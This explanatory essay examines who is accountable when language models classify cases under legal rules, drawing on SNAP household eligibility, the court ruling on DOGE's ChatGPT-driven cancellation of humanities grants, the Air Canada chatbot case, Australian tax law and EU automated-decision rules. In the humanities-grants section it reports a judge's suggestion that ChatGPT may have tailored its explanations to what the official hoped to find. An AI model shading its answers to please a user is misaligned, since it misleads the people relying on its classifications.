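# Who Is Accountable When a Language Model Applies Legal Categories

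## What it means for a model to classify under a rule

Legal classification means deciding whether facts fall within a category that a law defines and attaches consequences to, such as a payment, a duty or a prohibition. A tax office does it when it treats a worker as an employee, and a customs officer does it when she enters a shipment under one tariff heading instead of another. Most classifications are quick and uncontested. The hard ones involve disputed facts or words that could reasonably be read either way.

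Public agencies and companies have begun to put such questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models* (Pesch, 2025) describes authorities that are experimenting with general-purpose products and with models they train themselves on legal and administrative texts. It is not settled how far anyone can rely on the answers, whether a model may lawfully give them, or who is accountable for a wrong one.

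### Two adults in one apartment

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, pays benefits to households, not individuals, so a state agency has to decide who belongs to which household before it can calculate benefits. Under the definition Congress put in the U.S. Code, people who live together form one household if they "customarily purchase food and prepare meals together for home consumption". Someone who lives with others but customarily buys and cooks apart from them is a household of one.

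Ruth and Carl, for example, are unrelated adults who share an apartment. Ruth has no income, Carl earns $2,400 a month, and only Ruth wants to apply for SNAP. The US Department of Agriculture's memorandum *SNAP* (2026) gives the limits for the year from October 2026. In most of the country, a household of one may have a gross income of up to $1,729 a month and can receive at most $306. For a household of two, the income limit is $2,345 and the maximum benefit is $562. If Ruth is her own household and meets the program's other conditions, she gets $306. If she and Carl are one household, his wages count and put them over the income limit, so she gets nothing.

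According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026), 29 states and territories soften that cutoff with an option that lifts the gross income limit to twice the poverty line. There Ruth and Carl would pass the income test together, but the benefit is the maximum for the household's size minus 30 percent of its net income. Their net income would be $1,703 after subtracting a fifth of Carl's wages and the standard deduction of $217, so with no other deductions they would share $51 a month. The department now wants to abolish the option, according to Hooson's *New SNAP rule could see 6.3 million people lose benefits* (2026). Abolishing it would not change the meaning of "household", but a mistake about that meaning would cost Ruth more.

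Some living arrangements call for almost no judgment. Spouses who live together are one household, and so are parents and their children aged 21 or younger, even if they never share a meal. The eCFR's *Certification of Eligible Households* also sets rules for boarders and roomers. If Ruth paid Carl a reasonable sum for her meals, she would be a boarder and could not apply on her own. If she paid him only for the room, she would be a roomer and could apply on her own. For ordinary roommates, someone has to find out how they handle food.

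That part is fact-finding, and it can go wrong even when everyone agrees about the law. A case much like Ruth's ended in April 2025 with the New Jersey Department of Human Services' *Final Decision*. A county welfare office had asked a man for information about his roommate, received a letter from the roommate, and telephoned to clarify it. After the call, the official believed that the two shared meals and that the roommate helped pay for groceries, so the office ended the man's benefits. At a hearing, the man testified that they might shop or eat dinner together, but each bought and cooked his own food. The administrative law judge, an official who hears appeals against agencies, held that the phone call was not adequate proof and ordered back payments.

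Sometimes the evidence never gets that clear. Henson (2009), in *Decision of State Hearing Officer*, had to decide whether a West Virginia woman's household included the father of her child. His employer, the motor vehicle department and the child support office all had him at her address. She testified that he lived with his mother and ate fewer than half his meals at her home. Henson found her account inconsistent and ruled that he more likely than not lived there and shared over half his meals with her. The records are decent evidence of where the man lived and rather poor evidence of where he ate. (The rule on parents and children would have placed him in the household anyway, once he was living there with his child.)

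Even when the facts are fixed, a rule has to be interpreted, and the same federal definition can lead to two answers. Suppose Ruth and Carl cook together three evenings a week from shared groceries and otherwise buy and cook their own food. Whether they do this "customarily" depends on the guidance applied. The West Virginia manual that Henson applied in 2009 took the word to mean over 50 percent of meals in a month, and Kansas DCF's *Assistance Planning for the Food Assistance Program* likewise uses a majority of meals. By either measure, Ruth is a separate household. Under the State of Connecticut's *Purchase and Prepare*, people share food if they split the cost, help with the cooking, or eat from the same supply, with no minimum number of meals. Read literally, this guidance makes Ruth and Carl one group unless Ruth can show that she intends to buy and cook separately.

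Discretion is the freedom the law gives an official or agency to choose among lawful outcomes. A state may apply its own household policy to situations that the federal rules do not clearly address, provided it does so "fairly, equitably and consistently throughout the State". Caseworkers have some discretion too. The Illinois Department of Human Services' *Verification of Questionable Information* tells staff to use the applicants' particular circumstances to decide whether to check a doubtful statement.

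The line between interpretation and discretion is not sharp. West Virginia's 50 percent could be seen as a reading of "customarily" or as a policy choice that the word left open. A language model given only the federal text will still produce an answer about Ruth and Carl, and that answer will imply at least a rough threshold that no official chose.

### Who classifies what

In Ruth's case, an agency classifies a person, which is the most familiar setting. The person knows her own facts better than the agency does, has a strong reason to object to a mistake, and usually has a legal way to do so.

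An agency can also classify its own regulations or grants, for example to find which regulations go further than a statute requires or which grants fit a description that a new policy disfavors. This job looks well suited to a language model because the material is already text and there is no physical site to inspect. But the file may not mention the people affected by the result. A grant recipient will notice a cancellation, but someone whom a repealed safety rule used to protect may never learn that the rule was classified.

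In the remaining setting, a firm classifies itself or its product. For example, the EU's AI Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and a company often has to work out for itself whether its product is one. The company that makes this decision also takes on the heavier duties if the answer is yes, and there is no applicant to complain about the decision.

### What the model is there to do

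A model can play different parts in any of these settings. The most modest is answering a question. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes how Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case that depended on the word's meaning. Newsom treated this as an experiment and published his queries and the replies. He also asked about "toboggan", and ChatGPT gave the sled but not the knitted cap that the word means in some regions. Questions like these concern only interpretation, so the judge still has to find the facts and apply the word to them.

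A model that recommends goes further and proposes a result based on the case file. Pesch sketches such a system for building permits. The applicant files documents electronically, the model drafts a complete decision with an explanation, and an official issues the draft, alters it or writes something else. Either the text the model generates determines whether the draft grants or refuses the permit, or a separate component, such as a conventional rule-based program, determines this and the model only writes it up. An applicant could not tell from the letter which kind of system had produced it.

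A model decides, rather than recommends, when its output takes effect without anyone meaningfully examining it. The same software can do either, depending on what people do with its output. If an official signs two hundred of its drafts in an afternoon, the model is probably deciding, even if the drafts are formally classed as recommendations.

A model can instead translate the law into code. It reads the household regulation and writes an ordinary program that asks applicants about their shopping and cooking and returns "one household" or "two". The program then applies the same test to every case, without the model. Programmers and lawyers can inspect the program line by line before anyone uses it, which they cannot do with a model. But if the model translated "customarily" as "more than half of meals" and nobody noticed, the program applies that reading to every applicant in the state.

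### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, developers give it large amounts of text with parts missing and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the missing parts well. They then train it further on questions and answers or on people's ratings of its replies. When someone uses the model, it calculates which tokens are likely to come next given the prompt and what it has written so far, adds one, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. This procedure has no fixed step in which the model looks up the definition of "household" and applies it to the facts, unless a developer builds one around it. The words of the rule affect the output if they are in the prompt, but so may everything else in the prompt, including Ruth's surname and street.

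Pesch concludes that the reasons stated in a model's decision always differ from the reasons why the model produced it, and illustrates this with a fine under EU data protection law. A lawyer reasons that the consent was invalid because the box was pre-ticked, that the company therefore had no legal basis for using the data, and that the fine is due as a result. A model might write the same reasoning because, in the decisions it was trained on, "pre-ticked box" tends to appear near the words that impose a fine.

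"Always" seems too strong for current systems. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps can shape the result because each new token depends on the text before it. Still, a reader cannot tell from a fluent explanation alone that the rule determined the answer. She can learn more by comparing outputs. The answer should stay the same if only the surname in Ruth's file changes, but it should be able to change if the file names a different person as the one who buys the food. Pesch proposes a similar test for permits, submitting one application under a German name and then an Arabic one.

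Even a model that applies the rule faithfully can reason well and reach a wrong result if its evidence is wrong. Suppose a model had handled the New Jersey file instead of the official, with the note of that telephone call as its evidence. It would have written that the men were one household because they shared meals and the roommate contributed to the groceries. The legal reasoning would have been sound, but the note was wrong, and it took a hearing to discover the error.

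### Accountability, and what the law asks of agencies

Being accountable for a classification means having to explain it, correct it if it is wrong, and bear its legal consequences. These duties can fall to different bodies. In New Jersey, the state department confirmed the reversal and gave the grounds in writing, but the county office that had made the mistake was ordered to provide the missing benefits. Under the U.S. Code, a state agency that learns it has improperly denied benefits must promptly restore them, and must also take steps to prevent a recurrence if its own unlawful practices caused the error. The New Jersey man had already gone about seven weeks without benefits, which back payment does not undo. States may soon face financial consequences for such errors. According to the Congressional Research Service, from fiscal year 2028 a state may have to pay part of its benefit costs,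 depending on how accurate its payments are.

A language model can generate an explanation, and its developer can retrain it after an error, but it cannot owe arrears or appear as a defendant. A person or organization has to take on the parts of accountability that the model cannot.

Administrative law, which governs how public agencies treat people, has basic requirements that bear on who is accountable for a model's classifications. An agency needs legal authority for what it does. SNAP agencies must base eligibility solely on the criteria in the statute and the regulations, so an agency would exceed its powers if its model weighed an applicant's neighborhood, even if that improved the predictions. The agency must also consider the relevant facts and give reasons. According to Pesch, the duty to give reasons in EU and German law has two main purposes, which are to tell the person why she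 lost and to give a court or a higher authority something to review. Pesch holds that a model's text cannot fulfill this duty if it is sent without meaningful human involvement, but that an official who checks a draft and adopts its reasoning makes those reasons her own.

A fair hearing means a real chance to answer the case before someone who can change the outcome. In West Virginia, the investigators had written statements from the neighbors, but Henson excluded them because the woman could not question the people who made them. A court can also review whether the agency stayed within the law, and it is generally more willing to correct a misreading of a statute than to overturn a choice the statute left to the agency. These rules bind public bodies, but a company that classifies its own product owes nobody a hearing beforehand. If anyone finds out what it did, it mostly answers to a regulator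 or a court later.

People who accept these demands still disagree about what role a language model should have. Some hold that the agency or firm using a model must answer for the classification as if its own staff had made it. Others think this is not enough when a person's rights are at stake, and that a human official must make the classification. Others want governments to settle disputed interpretations in advance and publish them as executable code, so that the meaning of a word like "customarily" is not left to a model. And some argue that a model should be allowed to decide if tests show that it classifies more accurately than officials do.

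## The view that whoever uses the model answers for its classification

On this view, the law already settles who is accountable. A language model is a tool, and whoever adopts its output has made the classification. If the classification is unlawful, that person or organization is accountable for it, whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a chatbot produced the first draft.

On this view, a model's classification has no legal effect until someone with legal authority acts on it. If a model writes that Ruth and Carl are one household, Ruth loses her benefits only when the state agency, which has the legal power to decide her case, sends her a denial. That power comes with conditions, such as applying only the lawful criteria and giving her a hearing if she asks for one. If the agency could avoid those conditions by blaming its software, it would have a reason to automate the decisions it least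 wanted to defend.

The agency also controls most of what goes into the answer. It picks the model, writes the prompt, selects the documents and decides how many outputs to check. Ruth controls none of this. She knows which agency turned her down, but she has no contract with the model's developer and may never learn its name. If the agency answers for the result, she has someone to complain to and does not need to understand the software. (Whether the agency can then recover its costs from the vendor is a separate matter.)

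### How two officials labeled the humanities grants

In May 2026 a federal district judge in New York applied this reasoning to officials' use of ChatGPT. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled that the government had acted unlawfully when it ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). This federal agency funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. Her 143-page opinion draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to describe in unusual detail how the officials used the model.

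In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to DEI and a few related subjects. In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They were officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body that Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government before or judged humanities projects.

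Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the staff had marked not applicable. For each one, he supplied the short description from the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then giving a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and the government later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither official read the grant applications.

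Some of the labels are at least understandable. ChatGPT applied the DEI label to a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in Louisiana during Reconstruction, and to a study of the government boarding schools that took in Native American children. Others are hard to connect with any usual meaning of DEI. It applied the label to projects to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany, digitize old broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, and produce a scholarly edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome. Its explanation for the last was that the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". A series of discussions about Chinese American veterans received the label, but a program in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature did not.

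The prompt probably explains a good part of this. The words "at all" set a very low threshold, and without a definition the model had to supply its own. McMahon suggested another possibility, that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests what Fox hoped to find and wrote its explanations to suit him. She made no finding on this, and the West Texas answer shows that the model did not always agree. Either way, Fox wrote the question, and he could have changed it after reading a few dozen replies.

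Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the spreadsheets he used to draw up the list of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, saw them without knowing where they came from. On April 1 he told Fox by email that a grant should continue if the explanation made clear that it had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. Fox sent the termination letters under McDonald's name, from email addresses outside the agency. The version McMahon reproduced mentions the president's agenda and the agency's priorities, but neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

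McMahon counted 1,057 of the grants as terminated because this process labeled them DEI. Most of the others were terminated because they dated from the Biden administration, and only about 40 grants from those years survived. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify a single grant he had kept because he disagreed with a DEI explanation.

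### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon's finding that DOGE had no power over the grants would stand even if Fox had never used ChatGPT. Congress gave the power to make NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who must normally hear from a council of private citizens first. The statute provides for consequences when a recipient fails to carry out a grant's purposes, but it leaves that judgment to the chairperson too. No statute gave DOGE a role, and the president's orders gave it only an advisory one. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision, but McMahon looked at who had controlled the list and called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf". The person who signs a classification may not be the one who adopted it, so anyone who applies the instrument argument also has to look at who controlled the decision.

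She also held that the terminations violated the First Amendment. The government may choose its own message, but NEH grants pay for private expression. Scholars own their work, and the agency disclaims their opinions. Congress may decline to pay for an activity, but it had not barred the NEH from funding DEI and had told the agency to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture. Officials therefore could not take a grant back because they disliked the viewpoint they saw in it. Ending grants because they came from the Biden administration also violated the amendment because it penalized a perceived political association.

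The last ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule that limits when the government may treat people differently based on race, religion, sex and similar traits. Fox's search terms named such traits, and in hundreds of cases ChatGPT's only explanation for a label was that the project concerned a particular group. When lawyers questioned him, Fox stood by some of these labels, agreeing that the Colfax documentary was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". The government said that it was promoting merit and cutting waste, but McMahon found no evidence that anyone had compared the merit of the projects. She used the two veterans' programs to show that the traits themselves had caused the different treatment.

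The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this defense, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers without meaningful review. She compared the defense to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of citations made up by an AI system and then blames the AI. On equal protection, she added that the government could not treat the output as the act of an "independent, intervening actor", meaning someone whose own choice would break the causal link between the officials and the harm.

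This is about as clear a statement of the instrument argument as a court could give, but the facts made the case easy. Fox testified that he agreed with several of the labels, so the government would have had to answer for those even without the argument. McMahon also wrote that officials marked a grant for termination once it had the label, and that doing so for that reason was unlawful whether the label was right or wrong.

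The plaintiffs also claimed that the terminations were arbitrary, the usual complaint about a badly reasoned agency decision. McMahon did not decide that claim, because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds and recent Supreme Court orders have left it unclear which court may hear such claims about grants. Her ruling does not settle what happens when an agency uses a model to apply a lawful category, such as "household", and the model gets it wrong.

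She declared the terminations void, ordered the government to rescind the letters, and barred it from relying on them to spend the money elsewhere. She did not order it to pay the grants immediately. Recipients who want to enforce a right to payment under their grant agreements may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the federal government.

*Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reported the day after the ruling that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. According to ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*, a statement by the scholarly associations that sued, the winning side's own appeal in the litigation concerns the closing of NEH offices and programs, so it does not put the ruling on the grants at risk. *Federal Court Orders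 Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (Feldesman, 2026), a law firm's note on the case, says the ruling could help people challenge AI-assisted terminations at other agencies. Other judges do not have to follow a district court's ruling, though they may find its reasoning persuasive.

### An airline and its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar result in a private dispute two years earlier. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the reply linked to, ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused him a refund. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to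 pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another.

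The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot was probably an older system and not a language model. That hardly affects the reasoning, which would apply equally to a web page with the same mistake. The rule was also a company policy and not a law, although the question, much like Ruth's, was whether a person qualified.

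A more important limit is that Air Canada's liability depended on its carelessness as well as on the statement being its own. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness and a false statement that someone reasonably relied on. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have had a better defense if the chatbot then gave a rare wrong answer, even though that answer would still have counted as the airline's own.

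### When the user could not have seen the error

Fox could have caught many of the bad labels by reading them. Suppose instead that Ruth's state agency buys a model, tests it on a thousand old cases with good results, and has caseworkers review every draft. The developer then updates the model, which begins to treat a shared refrigerator as shared food in a small fraction of cases. It writes in its notes on Ruth's file that she and Carl "share food at home". The caseworker, who sees one file at a time, has no reason to doubt this, and Ruth loses $306 a month.

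The instrument argument needs no adjustment here to settle who must correct the result. Ruth is a household of one, the denial is wrong, and the agency must restore her benefits whether or not anyone was careless. The New Jersey county office would have owed the same back payments if a model had made the mistake instead.

Compensation for other losses is harder to get because the law often requires fault, as does much of discrimination law. Suppose the updated model also treats applicants with foreign surnames more harshly, and nobody at the agency knows. McMahon listed several ways in which a government can violate equal protection: it can classify people expressly by a trait such as race, apply a neutral rule in a deliberately discriminatory way, or adopt a policy that has unequal effects and a discriminatory purpose. She treated the humanities case as express classification because the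 traits appeared in the search terms and the explanations. A hidden bias is different because the agency adopted the output without a discriminatory purpose, and the model has no purpose that could be attributed to the agency. A court might still find that the model's reliance on surnames amounts to an express classification by the agency, but McMahon did not have to decide that. She did count it against DOGE that Fox had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

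People who hold the view reply that choosing an unsuitable tool is itself a fault. An agency that cannot tell when its model has changed, or has nothing to check the answers against, should realize this before using the model on anyone's benefits. The law already similarly faults employers who give a job to someone they should have known could not do it. In Ruth's case, the agency could have kept the old version of the model or repeated its thousand-case test after the update. The humanities case also supports this reply. Fox made his worst mistakes before ChatGPT answered anything, when he left the category undefined and supplied only summaries of the projects. McDonald testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

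The reply probably covers most of the errors that an agency could not have seen in the individual file. It needs a standard for what counts as suitable, though, and neither McMahon nor the Canadian tribunal had to set one. A model is not unsuitable just because it makes mistakes, since officials make them too. If the agency repeated its test and the new error was too rare to show up, it chose and used the tool reasonably. There is still a good argument that the agency should compensate Ruth, because it saves money by using the model and she does not, but this is an argument for strict liability, or liability without fault. Strict liability does not follow from calling the model an instrument, and courts and legislatures impose it only in some areas.

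A caseworker whose department requires her to use the model has adopted its output in Ruth's case, but she did not choose the model and may not be able to test it. McMahon's attention to actual control suggests that the department should answer for choosing the model. This works well enough for Ruth, since her claim is against the agency and not the caseworker. But it means that "the user" has to be an organization, and that blaming the person who clicked "approve" would often be a mistake.

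To show that an agency chose an unsuitable model, a person first has to learn that it used one. Ruth can contest her denial without hearing about a model, because she only has to show that she buys and cooks her own food. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. The use of ChatGPT came out only after McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and it produced about 3,700 more documents. Few people who lose a few hundred dollars a month could take a case that far. People affected when a model sorts rules, as in the US housing department's review of its regulations, would have even less information to start from.

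Accountability after the fact can also come too late to help much. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 NEH grant for a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. According to her complaint, the agency required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. DOGE ended the grant four weeks before its planned start on May 1, 2025. McMahon had blocked the agency from spending the money elsewhere during the case, but her final ruling came on May 7, 2026, a week after Kadetsky's grant year was over.

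## The view that a human official must make the classification

Some critics object to letting a model classify people even if the agency has to pay afterwards. They think the wrong happens when a rule takes effect against someone whose case no official has considered, and they would object even if the model made fewer mistakes than the staff. They think a model that always predicts the right classification still hasn't made one, just as an opinion poll that predicts every seat correctly hasn't elected anyone.

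On this view, a model may still search a file, flag a contradiction or draft a letter, as long as an official with the power to decide reaches the conclusion.

### Why accuracy would not be enough

One argument for this view is that when a legislature lets an official decide something, it gives the power to an office that has rules on appointment, training and supervision. McMahon's ruling on the humanities grants rested partly on this, since Congress had given the power over them to the NEH's chairperson. Senior officials have to delegate because they cannot read every file, but their delegates also hold offices, and a superior can instruct, discipline or dismiss them. The U.S. Code requires states to have a merit system for the staff who certify households for SNAP, which means hiring them for competence and not for political loyalty. If a model certified households, there would be no staff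 in that role for the rule to protect or restrain. But the rule does not mention software, and a court might well decline to read it as a ban on using a model.

A legislature can answer the argument from office by permitting a model to make the classification, but that would not answer someone who thinks that a decision needs a mind. To decide that Ruth and Carl are one household, somebody has to take in the facts, notice that some of them point the other way, and settle on an answer because of what the rule requires. A model writes a sentence that looks like the result of that process, but the reasons in the sentence may not be what produced it, as Pesch argued about the fine for a pre-ticked box. This matters little when the rule is that spouses who live together are one household, but more when the statutory test is whether something is "fair and reasonable", because then the weighing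 is most of what the legislature asked for.

Under the instrument argument, Ruth has an organization to sue, but on this view the agency also owes her a judgment by a person who can be held accountable for it. If a caseworker disbelieves Ruth's account of her own kitchen, Ruth can try to change the caseworker's mind, and a hearing officer can ask the caseworker to justify the denial. The caseworker may also have to defend it to a supervisor, or to her own conscience.

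These arguments do not always support the same result. If a contractor with no legal powers studied Ruth's file for an hour and wrote the denial, someone would have weighed the reasons, but without the authority to decide. If a caseworker with that authority signed the denial without reading it, nobody with authority would have weighed the reasons. An Australian court has considered a case similar to the second, although the letter in that case favored the person who received it.

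### A tax letter that nobody had decided to send

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, who had filed four years of returns late. In November 2014 he owed about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest, and the request went to an officer, Ian Celantano. After some telephone calls, Celantano typed information into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it without Celantano reading it first.

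According to the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by the end of January, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him that it was still considering his request about the interest. It refused the request, later said that the letter had gone out in error, and in 2016 waived only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again.

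All three appeal judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled against him, because they held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much, and he could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. The statute also supported the majority's view, since it allows a waiver only if the official is "satisfied" of certain things, and nothing suggested that Celantano had been.

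Kerr, the third judge, accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the conduct was within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but a letter sent in the usual way by the officer handling the case would pass, just as it would if Celantano had dictated it and signed it without checking what the typist had written. Kerr worried that agencies could otherwise disown their own letters by pointing to what an employee had been thinking. The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair but called the circumstances unusual, and Kerr doubted that they would stay that way.

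The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body. The software in the case was a letter template, which is far simpler than a language model. The majority's test would be harder to apply to a model. A court can ask an officer who used a template what he meant to send, but if a model had read the request and written the reply by itself, no person would have intended any particular reply.

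In this case the majority's rule protected the tax office from being held to its own letter, although the rule sounds like a safeguard against machines. It could also hurt Ruth. Suppose her agency's model sends a denial with no human involved. If that is not a decision, her application is still pending, she receives nothing in the meantime, and she may have no right to a hearing because there is no decision to appeal. *Deliberation and automation*, an article about the case, argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision" in the Australian statute on judicial review. The majority left some room for this by accepting that their general description might not suit every issue.

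Someone who wants humans to decide can agree with Kerr, because the duty to have an official consider the case binds the agency. If the agency breaks that duty, Ruth should be able to have the denial set aside, but the agency should not be able to treat its letter as if it had never existed.

### Europe's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law firm TLT lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it.

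The obvious way around the rule is to put a person at the end of the process. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The score was a statistical estimate of whether she would repay, not the output of a language model, and creditworthiness is more a commercial judgment than a legal category. SCHUFA argued that it had not made a decision, because the bank was free to lend to her.

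The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the agency had made no decision, it would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the bank using the score may not know how it was calculated. The law firm Bristows notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

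If Ruth lived in the EU and her caseworker almost always followed a model that said "one household", the model's output could count as the decision, whoever signed the letter. This is a real obstacle to human review in name only, though it makes legality depend on habits that an outsider can hardly see. Two offices could use the same software with the same instructions, and only one of them might be breaking the law. (How often reviewers do disagree with a machine is an empirical question with a literature of its own.)

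Article 22's exceptions show that the EU is far from treating human judgment as indispensable. A parliament may authorize fully automated decisions if it also provides suitable safeguards. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, but this comes after the machine has decided. Article 22 therefore gives more support to the view that people must be able to reach a responsible human than to the view that a human must make the initial decision.

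The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have replaced the "right not to be subject" to such decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed. It would also have let a company call automation necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the decision. The second change matters more for a bank, because having human loan officers would no longer count against automating loan decisions. The campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states settled their common position in October 2026 and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament.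 Until they agree, the existing article and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

### Where Germany allows full automation

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act, such as a permit, entirely by automatic means if a legal provision allows this and there is neither discretion nor a "Beurteilungsspielraum" (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). The German term is often translated as "room for judgment", but it refers more narrowly to a margin within which courts accept the authority's own assessment, for example when examiners grade a candidate.

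A vague word alone does not create such a margin. German courts normally decide for themselves what a vague term means and whether the facts fit it, on the theory that there is one correct answer. A word like "customarily" would therefore not rule out full automation under section 35a, even though two careful officials could easily disagree about Ruth and Carl. Although other questions also take thought, the section reserves for officials only the choices that the law has left to them, which is the argument from office.

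Section 35a would not apply to a German Ruth anyway, because tax and social benefits have their own provisions. These allow fully automated decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This test is more practical, but someone or something has to identify the reason. If a model sorts the cases, any case it classifies as ordinary never reaches a person.

Germany's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* of July 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) rewrote the act's rules on electronic communication but did not change section 35a.

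The interior ministry has also drafted a law on AI in asylum, visa and residence cases. Under the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2026), staff would remain entirely responsible for examining and deciding each case. Software could flag contradictory or unusual statements and, if there were well-founded doubts about an important statement, compare it with public information on the internet. An official would have to assess the result of that comparison by hand. The ministry wants the software because offices cannot process applications in a reasonable time and their practice is uneven. Although both problems come from relying on human officials, the draft would still leave the decisions to them.

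### Asking a model what a word means

Requiring an official to make the classification does not settle whether she may ask a model what the words of the rule mean. Kevin Newsom, the US appeals judge who asked ChatGPT about "landscaping", made the best-known case for allowing this in two separate opinions from 2024, neither of which binds other courts.

The first case, Snell v. United Specialty Insurance, concerned a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline and wanted his insurer to defend him after a girl was hurt on it. The court decided the case on another ground, so Newsom's experiment did not affect the outcome. He argued that courts often look for the ordinary meaning of words, and that models learn from vast amounts of ordinary writing, take account of context, and are inexpensive to consult. A judge can also publish her prompts, but readers can't see how many dictionaries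 she checked before choosing the definition she preferred. Newsom acknowledged that models make things up, that online text underrepresents some communities, and that lawyers could search for a prompt that produces the answer they want. He wanted judges to use models alongside dictionaries and other evidence, and he opposed judges simply adopting a chatbot's answer.

In the second case, United States v. Deleon, a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and his sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Dictionaries define the two words separately but not the phrase. Newsom asked three chatbots ten times each what the phrase meant. The replies varied in wording but shared the core idea of limiting someone's movement by bodily force or a device. He found the variation reassuring, because people asked the same question would not all use the same words either.

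That comparison is weaker than it looks, because thirty people would each draw on their own history of hearing and using the phrase, while ten replies from one chatbot all come from the same set of parameters. The replies differ largely because the software picks its words with some randomness. They are useful for showing how stable the chatbot's answer is, but not as a survey of speakers.

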